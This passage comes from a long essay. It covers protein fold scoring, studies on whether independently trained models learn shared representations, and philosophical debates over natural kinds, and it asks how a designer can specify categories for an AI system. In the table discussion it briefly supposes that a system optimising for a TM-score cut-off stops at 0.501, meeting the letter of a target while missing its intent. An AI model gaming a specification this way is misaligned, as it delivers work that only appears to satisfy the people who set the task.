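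TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

L is the length of the target protein, dᵢ is the distance between the i-th pair of matching residues, and d₀ = 1.24 ∛(L − 15) − 1.8, in ångströms. Identical structures score 1, and the usual cut-off for "same fold" is 0.5.

For two proteins of 100 residues each, d₀ is about 3.65 Å. Suppose 60 core residues lie 2 Å from their partners, while the other 40, in floppy loops, lie 10 Å away. Each core pair adds 0.77 to the sum and each loop pair adds 0.12, so the score is about 0.51 and the proteins have the same fold. If the core pairs were 2.2 Å apart instead, the score would be 0.49 and the folds would be different.

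The formula also penalizes the same distance less in larger proteins. If every residue is 4.5 Å from its partner, the score is 0.40 for a protein of 100 residues and 0.58 for one of 200. Zhang and Skolnick designed it this way so that unrelated proteins would get similar scores whatever their length.

Xu and Zhang (2010), in *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?*, found that about one in 1.8 million random gapless matches has a TM-score of 0.5 or more. A score of 0.5 is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, but it is poor evidence that experts would assign two proteins to the same fold. The probability that two proteins with that score share a fold is 13% in SCOP, a classification based mainly on expert judgement, and 37% in CATH, which is more automated. It rises quickly above 0.5, to 80% in CATH at a score of 0.6 and 90% in SCOP at 0.7. Some researchers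 use a different cut-off, such as the 0.45 in *Exploring the Universe of Protein Structures beyond the Protein Data Bank*.

SCOP and CATH also disagree about how to divide proteins into domains, the units they classify. A domain is a compact part of a protein that can fold on its own. *Systematic comparison of SCOP and CATH* (Csaba, Birzele and Zimmer, 2009) found that the domain boundaries were similar enough to compare for only about 70% of the proteins that appear in both. Among these proteins, it examined pairs of domains that SCOP puts in the same fold without suggesting a common ancestor. CATH classifies 18% of these pairs differently, but the two systems disagree about the fold in only 6%. In the other 12%, CATH also gives both domains the same fold but groups them as probable relatives. The systems disagree about folds more often when SCOP puts two domains in the same broad class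 but different folds. CATH gives about 11% of these pairs the same fold.

Some boundaries depend on function. *Merizo*, a paper on automatically dividing proteins into domains, describes an enzyme that the CATH classification splits into two domains based on their internal structures. Another classification, ECOD, treats the enzyme as one domain because its active site lies between the two halves and a split would break up the site.

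The other difficulty is that protein folds lack sharp boundaries. Jinrui Xu and Jianzhi Zhang (2016), in *Impact of structure space continuity on protein fold classification*, describe a small domain that resembles part of a larger one. Dividing by the length of the shorter domain gives the small domain a TM-score of 0.73 against two different folds. Dividing by the average length gives 0.70 and 0.48, which breaks the tie. When they allowed for the overlap between folds, about 12% of CATH's domains changed fold with the shorter length and about 4% with the average. Whether a partial match should count as much as a full one depends on what the biologist wants to know.

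### What a designer has to add

| Phrase in a specification | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|
| "Isomorphic to this system" | Which relations have to match |
| "The cup on the table" as one body | Almost nothing, since most pushes give the same answer |
| "The cloud", "the heap" or "the glacier" | An edge, a force or a length of time |
| "The same ship" a year later | Whether to follow the path or the matter |
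| "A chair" | Measurements that stand in for its use |
| "A crystal with space group 225" | How far atoms may be from their ideal positions |
| "The same fold" | A similarity score, the length it divides by and a cut-off |

Of these phrases, only "chair" depends on human interests in the way that "weed" does. But the designer should choose each tolerance or cut-off knowing that a system may search hard for anything that meets it. A system that has to produce a protein with a TM-score above 0.5 can stop at 0.501, and SCOP's experts would probably say that a protein with that score has the wrong fold.

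## Whether independently trained models learn the same categories

A designer can specify every tolerance and cut-off for a category without knowing whether the machine has learned that category. Researchers study this by giving the same inputs to models trained by different groups and measuring how similar the models' internal representations are. Since 2024, much of this work has focused on a single conjecture.

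### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues conjecture that neural networks with different architectures, training objectives and data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Similarly, a photograph and its caption both record part of the same scene, so a good enough model of either should end up representing the scene.

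They expect this partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broadly trained models are less likely to differ. Bigger models should also be more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple fits to their data, which is close to Minsky's argument that minds reach simple ideas first.

Testing the conjecture requires a measure of representational similarity, which is how alike two models arrange the same inputs internally. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and these give the input a position in a space with many dimensions. Inputs that the network treats alike end up close together. One network's numbers mean nothing to another network, but we can compare which inputs are neighbours. For each of n inputs, list its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and find what fraction of the two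 lists is the same. The neighbour overlap is the average of these fractions:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the list of input i's neighbours in model A. Suppose we give an image model photographs of five things, give a language model their captions, and set k to 1.

| Thing | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the language model | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Tennis ball | Lime | No |
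| Lime | Lemon | Lemon | Yes |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Tennis racket | No |
| Tennis racket | Guitar | Tennis ball | No |
| Guitar | Tennis racket | Tennis racket | Yes |

The image model groups things by how they look, and the language model groups them by what people say about them. The two models give the same neighbour for two of the five things, so the overlap is 0.4. Each thing has four possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would have an overlap of 0.25 on average.

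Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, where chance overlap is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with image models. The highest overlap between a language model and an image model was 0.16, so the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of each picture's ten neighbours. They leave open whether this is strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain. They also compared 78 image models with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

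They also made a map of colours from how often pixels of each colour appear near one another in photographs, and another from language models that had learned which words occur together. Both maps roughly matched human colour perception. People who can see colours wrote the text the language models learned from, which makes the second match less surprising.

### Four accounts of what converges

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons similarity scores can be high even when networks have nothing in common. On many measures, networks that use more numbers to represent each input get higher scores. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance.

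Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and repeating the whole analysis many times. This gives a threshold τ that shuffled data exceeds only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is:

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

They recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of language and vision models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs. They call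 this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the models agree even about neighbours. Suppose we add a ukulele and an amplifier to the five things in the table. The image model would then put the guitar nearest the ukulele, and the language model would put it nearest the amplifier. Both models had matched the guitar with the tennis racket only because the original five things included no closer match.

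The overlap between language and vision models also fell with real data, from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections, so the measure itself still worked. The overlap between language and vision was stable only when k was kept at 1% of the collection. For 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours, which tests little more than whether the models agree on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent improvements on tests of reasoning and knowledge had not brought them any closer to vision models.

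Richer captions didn't close the gap either. Agreement between language and vision models rose with caption length, up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Details missing from the captions therefore don't fully explain the gap. Language models and vision models each represent fine detail consistently, but they organise it differently.

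*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between measures of which inputs are linked and measures of how long those links are, rather than between local and global measures. For each model, the researchers found the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, then counted how many links two models share. Although this measure is global, the similarity it found remained after calibration and generally rose with ability, almost exactly as neighbour overlap did.

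They then required the lengths of the shared links to match too. At the loosest setting, a link whose length differed by 10% between the models counted as 0.91 of a match, and the models kept about 85% of their scores. At a stricter setting, the same link counted as 0.39 of a match, and the models kept between 35% and 39%. When the link counted for almost nothing, the models kept less than 6%. Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, but the tendency for better models to agree more also faded.

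Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies seem to conflict because they apply criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For example, models that agree on all distances must also agree on all neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The original hypothesis is that models agree by the strongest criterion, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weakest.

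They also question each of the newer results:

- The loss of the global trend can come from calibrating the best match over many layers. For one family of language models, this calibration turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibrated CKA kept its trend.
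- The collapse on large collections is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024.
- The shortest network always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those that the models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one.

It therefore remains an open question whether models converge globally. The second reply is weaker than it may seem, because Koepke and colleagues also say that a larger collection makes the test finer. The disagreement is about whether models have to match at that fine scale to count as converging.

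Small differences between models' categories often matter when those categories are used to specify a task. Broad agreement is enough for a system that sorts photographs of cars from photographs of boats. But the edges of a category matter once a system optimises hard for it, and language and vision models agree least on fine distinctions.

### Language models that are more alike before training

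In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that language models were less alike after training than with random weights, the opposite of what we would expect if training made models converge. They gave 14 models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

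The likely explanation is that all these models are transformers. Networks of similar design process the same sentence in similar ways even before training, which then makes them specialise. Shuffling wouldn't reveal this, because it tests only whether two models have any relationship at all, and untrained networks that read the same sentence do have one. The problem is probably smaller when comparing language and vision models, which receive different inputs.

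However, the size of the fall is uncertain. In the same paper, trained models average 0.274 in the layers labelled "post-decision" and 0.897 on hard problems, so the result depends heavily on what is compared. The result still shows that a high score alone is poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits the idea that learners converge on what a task requires.

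### Models of matter

Models of molecules and materials are closer to the domain-restricted systems that a cautious designer would want. Many are interatomic potentials, which use the positions of atoms to predict their energy and the forces between them. Their training data comes mostly from quantum-mechanical calculations, not human writing.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared the representations of 59 models using several measures, including one related to neighbour overlap. The models took atomic positions, molecules written as strings of letters, or protein sequences as input, and a few were ordinary language models. On familiar kinds of material, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best model. The representations of string-based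 models also partly matched those of models that used atomic positions, even though the strings don't specify a molecule's exact shape.

One exception was MACE-OFF, a model trained only on small molecules, which predicted their energies very well but was not much like the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a representation that works for its narrow subject but transfers poorly to others. This is a problem for designers of domain-restricted systems, because those systems also have a narrow subject.

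The models had been trained mostly on inorganic materials, and when given large, complicated molecules, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. On the overall measures, they agreed more about these molecules than about familiar materials, because their representations left out the same information. Agreement between models can therefore reflect what they have all failed to learn.

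The models grouped by training data on familiar materials, but by model design on unfamiliar molecules. On the familiar materials, two different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than one design trained on two datasets.

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, reached a similar overall conclusion with seven models. They described each atom by its similarity to 100 reference atoms, which put all the models into the same coordinates. The models then arranged the chemical elements in much the same way, for example by grouping the halogens together. A network with random weights showed no such pattern, so in this case training did create the shared structure.

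But neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair of models. It was close to zero between the two Orb-v3 models and the models with rotational symmetry built into their design, such as the MACE family. Edamadaka and colleagues, by contrast, had found that one version of Orb-v3 agreed strongly with MACE.

Differences in method may explain much of this conflict. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over all the atoms in a structure before comparing models, while Li and Walsh calculated neighbour overlap for the surroundings of individual atoms, which is a finer test. Li and Walsh also report that the overlap was higher before they converted the models to shared coordinates, so the conversion may have removed some of the agreement.

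Another of their results, which matters more for specifications, concerns two crystal forms of titanium dioxide. They calculated how each model represents the difference between the two forms. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the other models' representations of this difference scored between 0.14 and 0.47 against that of the largest MACE model. The models' representations of titanium dioxide are broadly similar, but their representations of what distinguishes its forms are not, and the ritonavir case showed that the form can be what matters.

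### Can one model's contents be read from another's?

A designer needs to find the value of her own variable in the machine's model, and overlap scores don't directly measure whether she can. For example, two models could both record temperature exactly but organise everything else differently. Their overlap score would be low, but she could still find the temperature in the machine's model.

Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, point out that a model could store the energy as one number and fill the rest of its representation with unrelated features. Low similarity between models' representations is therefore weak evidence that the models don't share a particular concept.

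For their own measure, they find the best linear map from one model's numbers to another's and test it on new atoms. An error of 0 means the map works perfectly, and an error of 1 means it recovers almost nothing. Squaring the error gives the share of the variation that the map misses.

| Models compared | Error with one map for everything | Variation missed | Error with a separate map for each neighbourhood | Variation missed |
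|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0.66 | about 44% | 0.37 | about 14% |
| Four versions of MACE, trained on different datasets | 0.31 | about 10% | 0.12 | about 1% |

The four models therefore share a good deal, but no single simple map translates between them well. A more complicated map might do better, and the separate maps are a step in that direction. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that some function exists, so these errors don't contradict it, but they suggest that a designer may have to work hard to find that function.

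The error also depends on the direction of reconstruction. MACE's numbers could be reconstructed fairly well from those of the other three models, while the numbers of a model called DPA-3.1 were the hardest to reconstruct. This makes sense if one model contains distinctions that another has dropped. A designer only needs to translate from the machine's model to her word.

### Do learners find the variables that physicists use?

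In mechanics, researchers can compare what a network learns with variables and laws that physicists already know. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, trained networks to predict the next frames of videos of moving systems and estimated how many variables each network needed. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) has four variables, the angle and rotation speed of each pendulum. Their method estimated about 4.7.

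The network came close to the right number of variables, but they weren't always the textbook ones. When Chen and colleagues restarted the training, they got the same number of variables but a different set each time. Zhang and Xu found the same freedom in thermodynamics, where one observer can track a mixture of the quantities that another tracks separately. The pendulum seems to determine how many variables the network finds, but which ones it finds depends partly on chance in training.

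In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) asked whether more evidence would narrow the choice of theory. They built a network that could represent a theory of motion in either of two standard forms, the Hamiltonian, which uses positions and momenta, or the Lagrangian, which uses positions and velocities. Both forms give the same predictions for ordinary mechanical systems. The researchers trained many copies of the network from different random starting points, using more and more physical systems.

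As the number of systems grew, the copies increasingly learned the same theory, although they sometimes split into groups with different theories. They tended to move from the Hamiltonian form to the Lagrangian form as the systems became more complicated. The growing agreement supports the idea that a wider range of problems leaves learners fewer ways to differ. But every copy had the same design, which was built around the theories physicists use, so the experiment can't show that a very different learner would arrive at either form.

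Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a learner has found the law at all. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law is:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

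Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula recovered from the transformer made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that good prediction will produce the right concepts, but the task may explain much of it. A learner that has seen part of an orbit can continue the ellipse without the concept of force. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained it. Force is useful here but not indispensable, like the category "top half" in the pixel game. A learner that also had to predict falling stones, tides and rockets would benefit much more from finding it. The same reasoning helps explain why Kuroyanagi and Yuge's network found entropy, since their question was hard to answer without it.

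*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the original conjecture to world models, which predict how an environment will change. It proposes that all sufficiently capable world models of the same environment should share one representation, because they all have to predict the same changes. The experiments partly supported this, but also showed that the models' architectures limit how far their representations converge.

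### What the models share besides the world

Two models can learn the same categories because they both represent the world well, or because people made them in similar ways. The experiments so far don't separate these explanations.

Human data is the most obvious thing that language and image models share. People took the photographs, chose which ones to put on Wikipedia and wrote the captions. If an image model and a language model both group wedding dresses with wedding cakes, this may reflect what people photograph and write about together more than the physical properties of the objects.

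Models may also converge because their developers use similar methods. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI systems reason like people, and that designs may succeed because they suit the available computer chips. Both would make models more alike even if other kinds of intelligence were possible. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated, partly because a statistical model of reality isn't itself a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

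Scientific data only partly solves the first problem. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared how models represent galaxies in images and in spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. Agreement generally rose with model size. Nobody wrote captions for the galaxies, but people built the telescopes and chose where to point them. Similarly, the energies in materials datasets come from approximations that chemists chose, for structures that interested them. Edamadaka and colleagues' finding that models group by dataset shows that such choices affect what models learn.

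Agreement between models that comes from shared human data is useful if a designer only wants a machine to understand her word. But she can't use it to show that a category isn't specifically human, which was the reason for appealing to convergence. She can also learn little from it about a system that has never had human data, which is the kind she would have to build.

Restricting a system to one domain can keep it ignorant of people, but may also make it less likely to learn the same categories as other systems. Huh and colleagues say their argument for convergence holds only for systems that have to do many tasks well. A system with one narrow purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with how the world is organised, as the orbit predictor did. A designer could try to partly offset this by giving the system a wide range of problems within its subject, such as many kinds of reaction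 and classes of material. Fu, Liu and Tegmark did this with mechanics.

### What a decisive test would need

A better experiment would begin with a world whose important variables the researchers already know. Wentworth proposed a simulated world. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, in a second paper called *The Platonic Universe*, suggest using galaxies, because astronomers already have a short list of physical quantities that describe them. A simulation would also let researchers control the instruments.

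Suppose we simulate a fluid flowing through heated pipes and test whether independently trained models learn the concept of temperature. One model could get pressure readings and another could get the positions of drifting particles. The models should train on separate runs of the simulation and have different architectures, including at least one that isn't a transformer. They also need different goals, such as predicting the flow at an outlet and predicting where a pipe will crack. None of them should start from a network trained on pictures or text produced by people.

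The researchers would then change these conditions one at a time, because each possible failure would have a different explanation. If agreement disappears when only the goals differ, *Abstractions are not Natural* was right that categories come from what a learner is scored on. If it disappears when only the designs differ, similar architecture explains much of the agreement in today's models. If it survives all the changes together, temperature is strongly convergent, at least for learners of that world.

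The result depends as much on how agreement is measured as on the learners. The researchers should decide in advance how strong a match they require, and compare the result with both shuffled data and untrained networks. They should also test translation directly by finding a simple map from each learner's internal numbers to the true temperature and trying it on pipes and flows that were not in the learner's training data. To check that a learner uses temperature, they could alter its representation inside the network and see whether the predictions change as they would for a hotter or colder fluid. This check is necessary because a network can contain information that has little effect on its output. Usama and Chang used a language model's internal numbers to predict whether its answers were correct, and did slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome, but removing that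 information changed at most 5.5% of answers on average.

The hardest part of the test would be to have an optimiser search for states of the fluid in which the translated variable differs from the true temperature. The experiments on language, vision and matter mostly measured average agreement on inputs that people had collected, not on inputs that a system pursuing a target might produce.

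## The objection that every classification depends on interests

Even if very different models passed every part of such a test, some philosophers would deny that their shared categories were independent of interests. They argue that there are far more ways to group things than anyone could use, and that the world alone doesn't determine which few a learner uses. The learner's habits, makeup or interests must also play a part. If they are right, it is a mistake to hope for a vocabulary that doesn't depend on any particular kind of learner.

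### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" in the 1950s. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and because it was examined before 2030, it is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that the first emerald dug up in 2030 will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

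Whether the definition of a color word mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" with a date, as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise".

Goodman concluded that the evidence doesn't determine which predicates we may project, meaning extend from examined cases to new ones. His answer was to choose the more entrenched predicate. People have used "green" in many past predictions and have never used "grue", so we should project "green". This makes good prediction depend partly on the history of a language, and a machine or an alien could have a language with a different history.

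Learners also have a physical reason to prefer "green". A sensor tuned to green light works the same way in 2029 and 2031, while a grue detector also needs a calendar and a record of what people have examined. A follower of Goodman could reply that "works the same way" already assumes our vocabulary. This is a fair objection to a justification of our predictions. But the argument from convergence only has to explain why different learners would project the same predicates, and the extra machinery that a learner built from ordinary parts needs to track grue is enough to explain that.

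Predicates less exotic than grue are more of a problem for a designer. Two predicates can agree on every case examined so far and differ elsewhere, even when neither is defined in terms of a date. The image classifier's "apple" and the human "apple" are an example. No finite set of examples rules out every such predicate.

### The ugly duckling

The physicist Satosi Watanabe raised a related problem about similarity. His "theorem of the ugly duckling" implies that two swans have no more in common than a swan and a duckling do, if we count everything they have in common.

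Take two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. If any collection of birds counts as a grouping, there are eight:

{ }, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D}, {A, B, D}

The two swans share exactly two groupings, {A, B} and {A, B, D}, and swan A and the duckling also share two, {A, D} and {A, B, D}. Counting differences doesn't separate the duckling from the swans either, because swan A belongs to two groupings that exclude swan B and two that exclude the duckling. With n things there are 2ⁿ groupings, and any two of the things share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. For ten things, that is 256 out of 1,024.

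To get the expected answer, we have to give some groupings more weight than others. If {A, B} has weight 10 and every other grouping has weight 1, the two swans have a shared weight of 11, while swan A and the duckling have a shared weight of 2. But this result depends entirely on the weights, and the theorem doesn't supply them. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both.

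One reply is to deny that every grouping corresponds to a real property. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, accepted properties formed with "and" but none formed with "or" or "not". Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, argues that this restriction leaves each thing with at most one property, so that different things never resemble each other. He prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by their "naturalness or importance". Weighting by naturalness is very different from weighting by importance, because importance usually means importance to someone.

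A learner that makes predictions can also weight properties by how much they help it predict others. In a large population of birds, knowing that one is a swan helps to predict its diet, voice and flight, while knowing that it hatched on a Tuesday hardly helps at all. Natural latents make this idea exact for a given set of observables, but someone or something still has to determine what the learner predicts.

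### Cooks, timber merchants and botanists

The philosopher John Dupré accepts that the world contains real differences between things, but thinks there are too many for any one classification to capture. Dupré (1999) defines taxonomic pluralism as the view that no way of classifying organisms is uniquely correct, and that different schemes suit different theoretical and practical purposes. He calls his version "promiscuous realism". Ludwig explains in *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification* that it extends even to "culinary kinds", because the properties that matter to a cook are as real as those that matter to a biologist.

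Botanists put cabbage, kale, broccoli and cauliflower in a single species, but cooks treat them as different vegetables. The timber trade uses the name "cedar" for both western red cedar and cedar of Lebanon, which have fragrant wood that resists rot, but botanists put the first in the cypress family and the second in the pine family. None of these groupings is mistaken, because botanists classify by descent, cooks by flavour and texture, and timber merchants by how the wood behaves.

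Classification in chemistry could also depend on interests, though chemistry looks like a much safer source of neutral terms. Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* cites the philosopher Robin Hendry's suggestion that chemists classify elements by atomic number because they wanted to explain certain transformations of matter. If early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have used atomic weight as well, which could have made neon-20 and neon-22 different elements.

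Franklin-Hall uses the influence of scientists' priorities on their categories to argue against natural kinds that are wholly independent of us. If nature had its own list of kinds, unrelated to anyone's priorities, it would be a remarkable coincidence for scientists' categories to match it. A realist might answer that failed predictions would correct bad priorities. But an inquirer who cared only about very coarse patterns would use categories that seem odd to us and still succeed by their own standards, so nothing would prompt a correction.

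This objection is a good argument against the claim that science has found the one true classification. The argument from convergence requires only that different learners arrive at the same categories, whether or not one true classification exists.

Dupré's examples also don't depend on interests in the way "weed" does. Cooks' interests explain why we have a word for broccoli, but a plant is still broccoli if a cook loses interest in it. A machine can therefore use biology to apply the word, although a designer can't assume that it will already have the category.

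### Lewis and Boyd on which properties count

David Lewis agreed in 1983 that any two things share infinitely many properties, but he held that some properties are more natural than others. The perfectly natural ones are roughly those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined from these. "Green" is more natural than "grue" because a definition of "grue" has to mention green, blue and a date. The weights missing from the ugly duckling theorem would then come from the world rather than from anyone's interests.

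Lewis's view works best close to fundamental physics. A definition of "duck" in terms of particles would be unimaginably long, and a definition of "duck or teapot" might be only about twice as long, although only "duck" is a useful category. Comparing "broccoli" with "cedar" by the length of their definitions seems hopeless. We also have no independent way to check which properties are natural, which is Franklin-Hall's problem again.

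The philosopher Richard Boyd's account is easier to apply to living things. He holds that many natural kinds are "homeostatic property clusters", groups of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Jaguars resemble one another because they interbreed and inherit their traits. No single trait is essential, so a jaguar with three legs is still a jaguar. The clustering also makes the category useful, because someone who has seen only a jaguar's coat and paws can infer a good deal about its diet, anatomy and young.

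Ludwig, in *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, uses a weaker version from the philosopher Matthew Slater, which leaves out the mechanism. It is enough that some of the properties reliably indicate the others in the circumstances that matter:

P(the other properties | some of the properties) ≈ 1

Slater compares this to a clique of friends. Anyone who spots three of them at the mall has good reason to expect the rest.

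Clusters explain why "swan" deserves more weight than "hatched on a Tuesday", but they don't always favour a single classification. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala put bats and birds in one group, *ch'iich'*. Both have wings, light bones, a high metabolism, similar predators and a role in spreading seeds. Evolution produced this real cluster by adapting two separate lineages to flight. Zoologists put bats with the mammals because of a different cluster, based on ancestry and internal anatomy. Ludwig argues that the Itza' aren't focusing on the wrong properties, since ecological relations matter more to them than ancestry does.

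Some biological properties also don't follow the main cluster. A person with type A blood shares that type with most chimpanzees, but not with a sibling who has type O. Franklin-Hall gives similar examples from immunology and tooth wear. Someone who studied only such features might have little use for species.

### From independence to robustness

Franklin-Hall accepts that natural kinds depend on us but tries to limit how much. The simplest view of this sort, that the natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims, has an absurd consequence. If people had cared only about picking out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four things would have been a natural kind.

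She therefore defines a natural kind as a "categorical bottleneck", a category that serves actual inquirers well and also most of their "neighbouring agents", possible inquirers with somewhat different scientific aims and mental abilities. The name refers to the neck of a bottle, where liquid from every part meets as it pours.

Bottlenecks exist partly because properties cluster. If one inquirer cares about what jaguars eat and another cares about their skeletons, both still need the category "jaguar". Bottlenecks also exist because some things play a part in many different processes. Neurons help explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so inquirers who study very different behaviours have a use for "neuron". The constellations are not a bottleneck, because sailors could have grouped the stars differently and navigated just as well.

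Franklin-Hall gives no formula, but we can write a simple one. For a category C and a range of inquirers a:

R(C) = Σ w(a) · s(C, a)

Here s(C, a) is 1 if the category serves inquirer a well and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w(a) add to 1. A category that was completely independent of interests would score 1 for every conceivable range of inquirers. Probably no category would, because the range could always include someone who cares only about ceiling fans and a geranium. But a category can score close to 1 over a wide range, and some categories score much higher than others.

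Ludwig objects that the range and the weights also depend on our priorities. The Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico have a category, *tsa' wakax*, for certain small, brownish, short-lived mushrooms that grow on grassland. These properties probably go together reliably enough to be useful in the highlands where the Tzeltal live, but probably not elsewhere, so mycologists who study mushrooms worldwide have no such category. The Tzeltal category may be a bottleneck if the range includes only Highland Maya communities, but not if it includes the mycologists. Franklin-Hall says we can tell intuitively which inquirers are close to us. Ludwig doubts this works for real inquirers, who share some aims and not others, because someone has to judge which aims matter most.

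This objection is right, and Franklin-Hall concedes that we set the threshold. But the weights matter only for categories that fail some of the inquirers. A category that serves nine out of ten inquirers scores 0.9 if all ten count equally and 0.5 if the one it fails counts for half the total, while a category that serves all ten scores 1 whatever the weights. A designer can avoid disputes about weights by using only categories that serve all ten, but the vocabulary will be smaller, and the designer still has to choose the ten inquirers.

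### Mayr's birds

Species are the standard test of these views, because people with very different lives have named the same animals. In 1928 the ornithologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea and wrote down the local name for each. He later told the Academy of Achievement that he had found 137 species and that the local people had 136 names for them. Only two species, both dull green warblers, shared a name. Mayr took this as evidence that both groups were dealing with "the same non-arbitrary discontinuities of nature".

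The figures in Mayr's 1963 account and the interview are consistent, but they come from one locality, and Mayr compiled both lists. He also sent local hunters to find particular birds by their local names, which could have made him less likely to find a species that had no name. In another interview, for Web of Stories, he said that these people knew every bird because they relied on birds for protein. Their interest was therefore practical, while Mayr was building a museum collection, and this difference makes the match more impressive for Franklin-Hall's purposes.

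Later studies found lower rates of agreement, which Ludwig brings together.

| Who named what | Local categories that match one scientific category |
|---|---|
| Arfak Mountains, birds | 135 of 136 |
| Fore, New Guinea, birds | 85% of 110 |
| Tzeltal, Mexico, animals | 44% to 92%, depending on the method |
| Tzeltal, Mexico, plants | 61% |

Mayr's result is among the closest matches found between folk and scientific classification. The match is usually good for birds and other conspicuous vertebrates, and worse for plants. The Hanunóo of the Philippines, for example, distinguished more than 1,800 kinds of plant, while botanists recognised fewer than 1,300 species among the same plants.

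The anthropologist Scott Atran suggested that people may agree because they have similar minds, and not because nature has only one set of gaps to find. This would explain why cultures around the world also have categories like "tree", "bug" and "hawk", which correspond to no group in modern biology. Stringer (2024) likewise attributes the universal features of folk classification mostly to visual perception. This possibility is a serious problem for anyone who cites Mayr's birds as evidence about all capable learners, because the hunters and the ornithologist were all human.

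Ludwig's best reply uses the example of jaguars, which a zoologist identifies by anatomy, genes and ancestry. Someone else might classify animals only by how likely they are to attack and what to do when meeting one. The two classifiers use none of the same properties, but both end up with the category "jaguar" because all these properties belong to one cluster. The second classifier is imaginary, so the example explains how agreement could arise without shared criteria but doesn't show how often it does.

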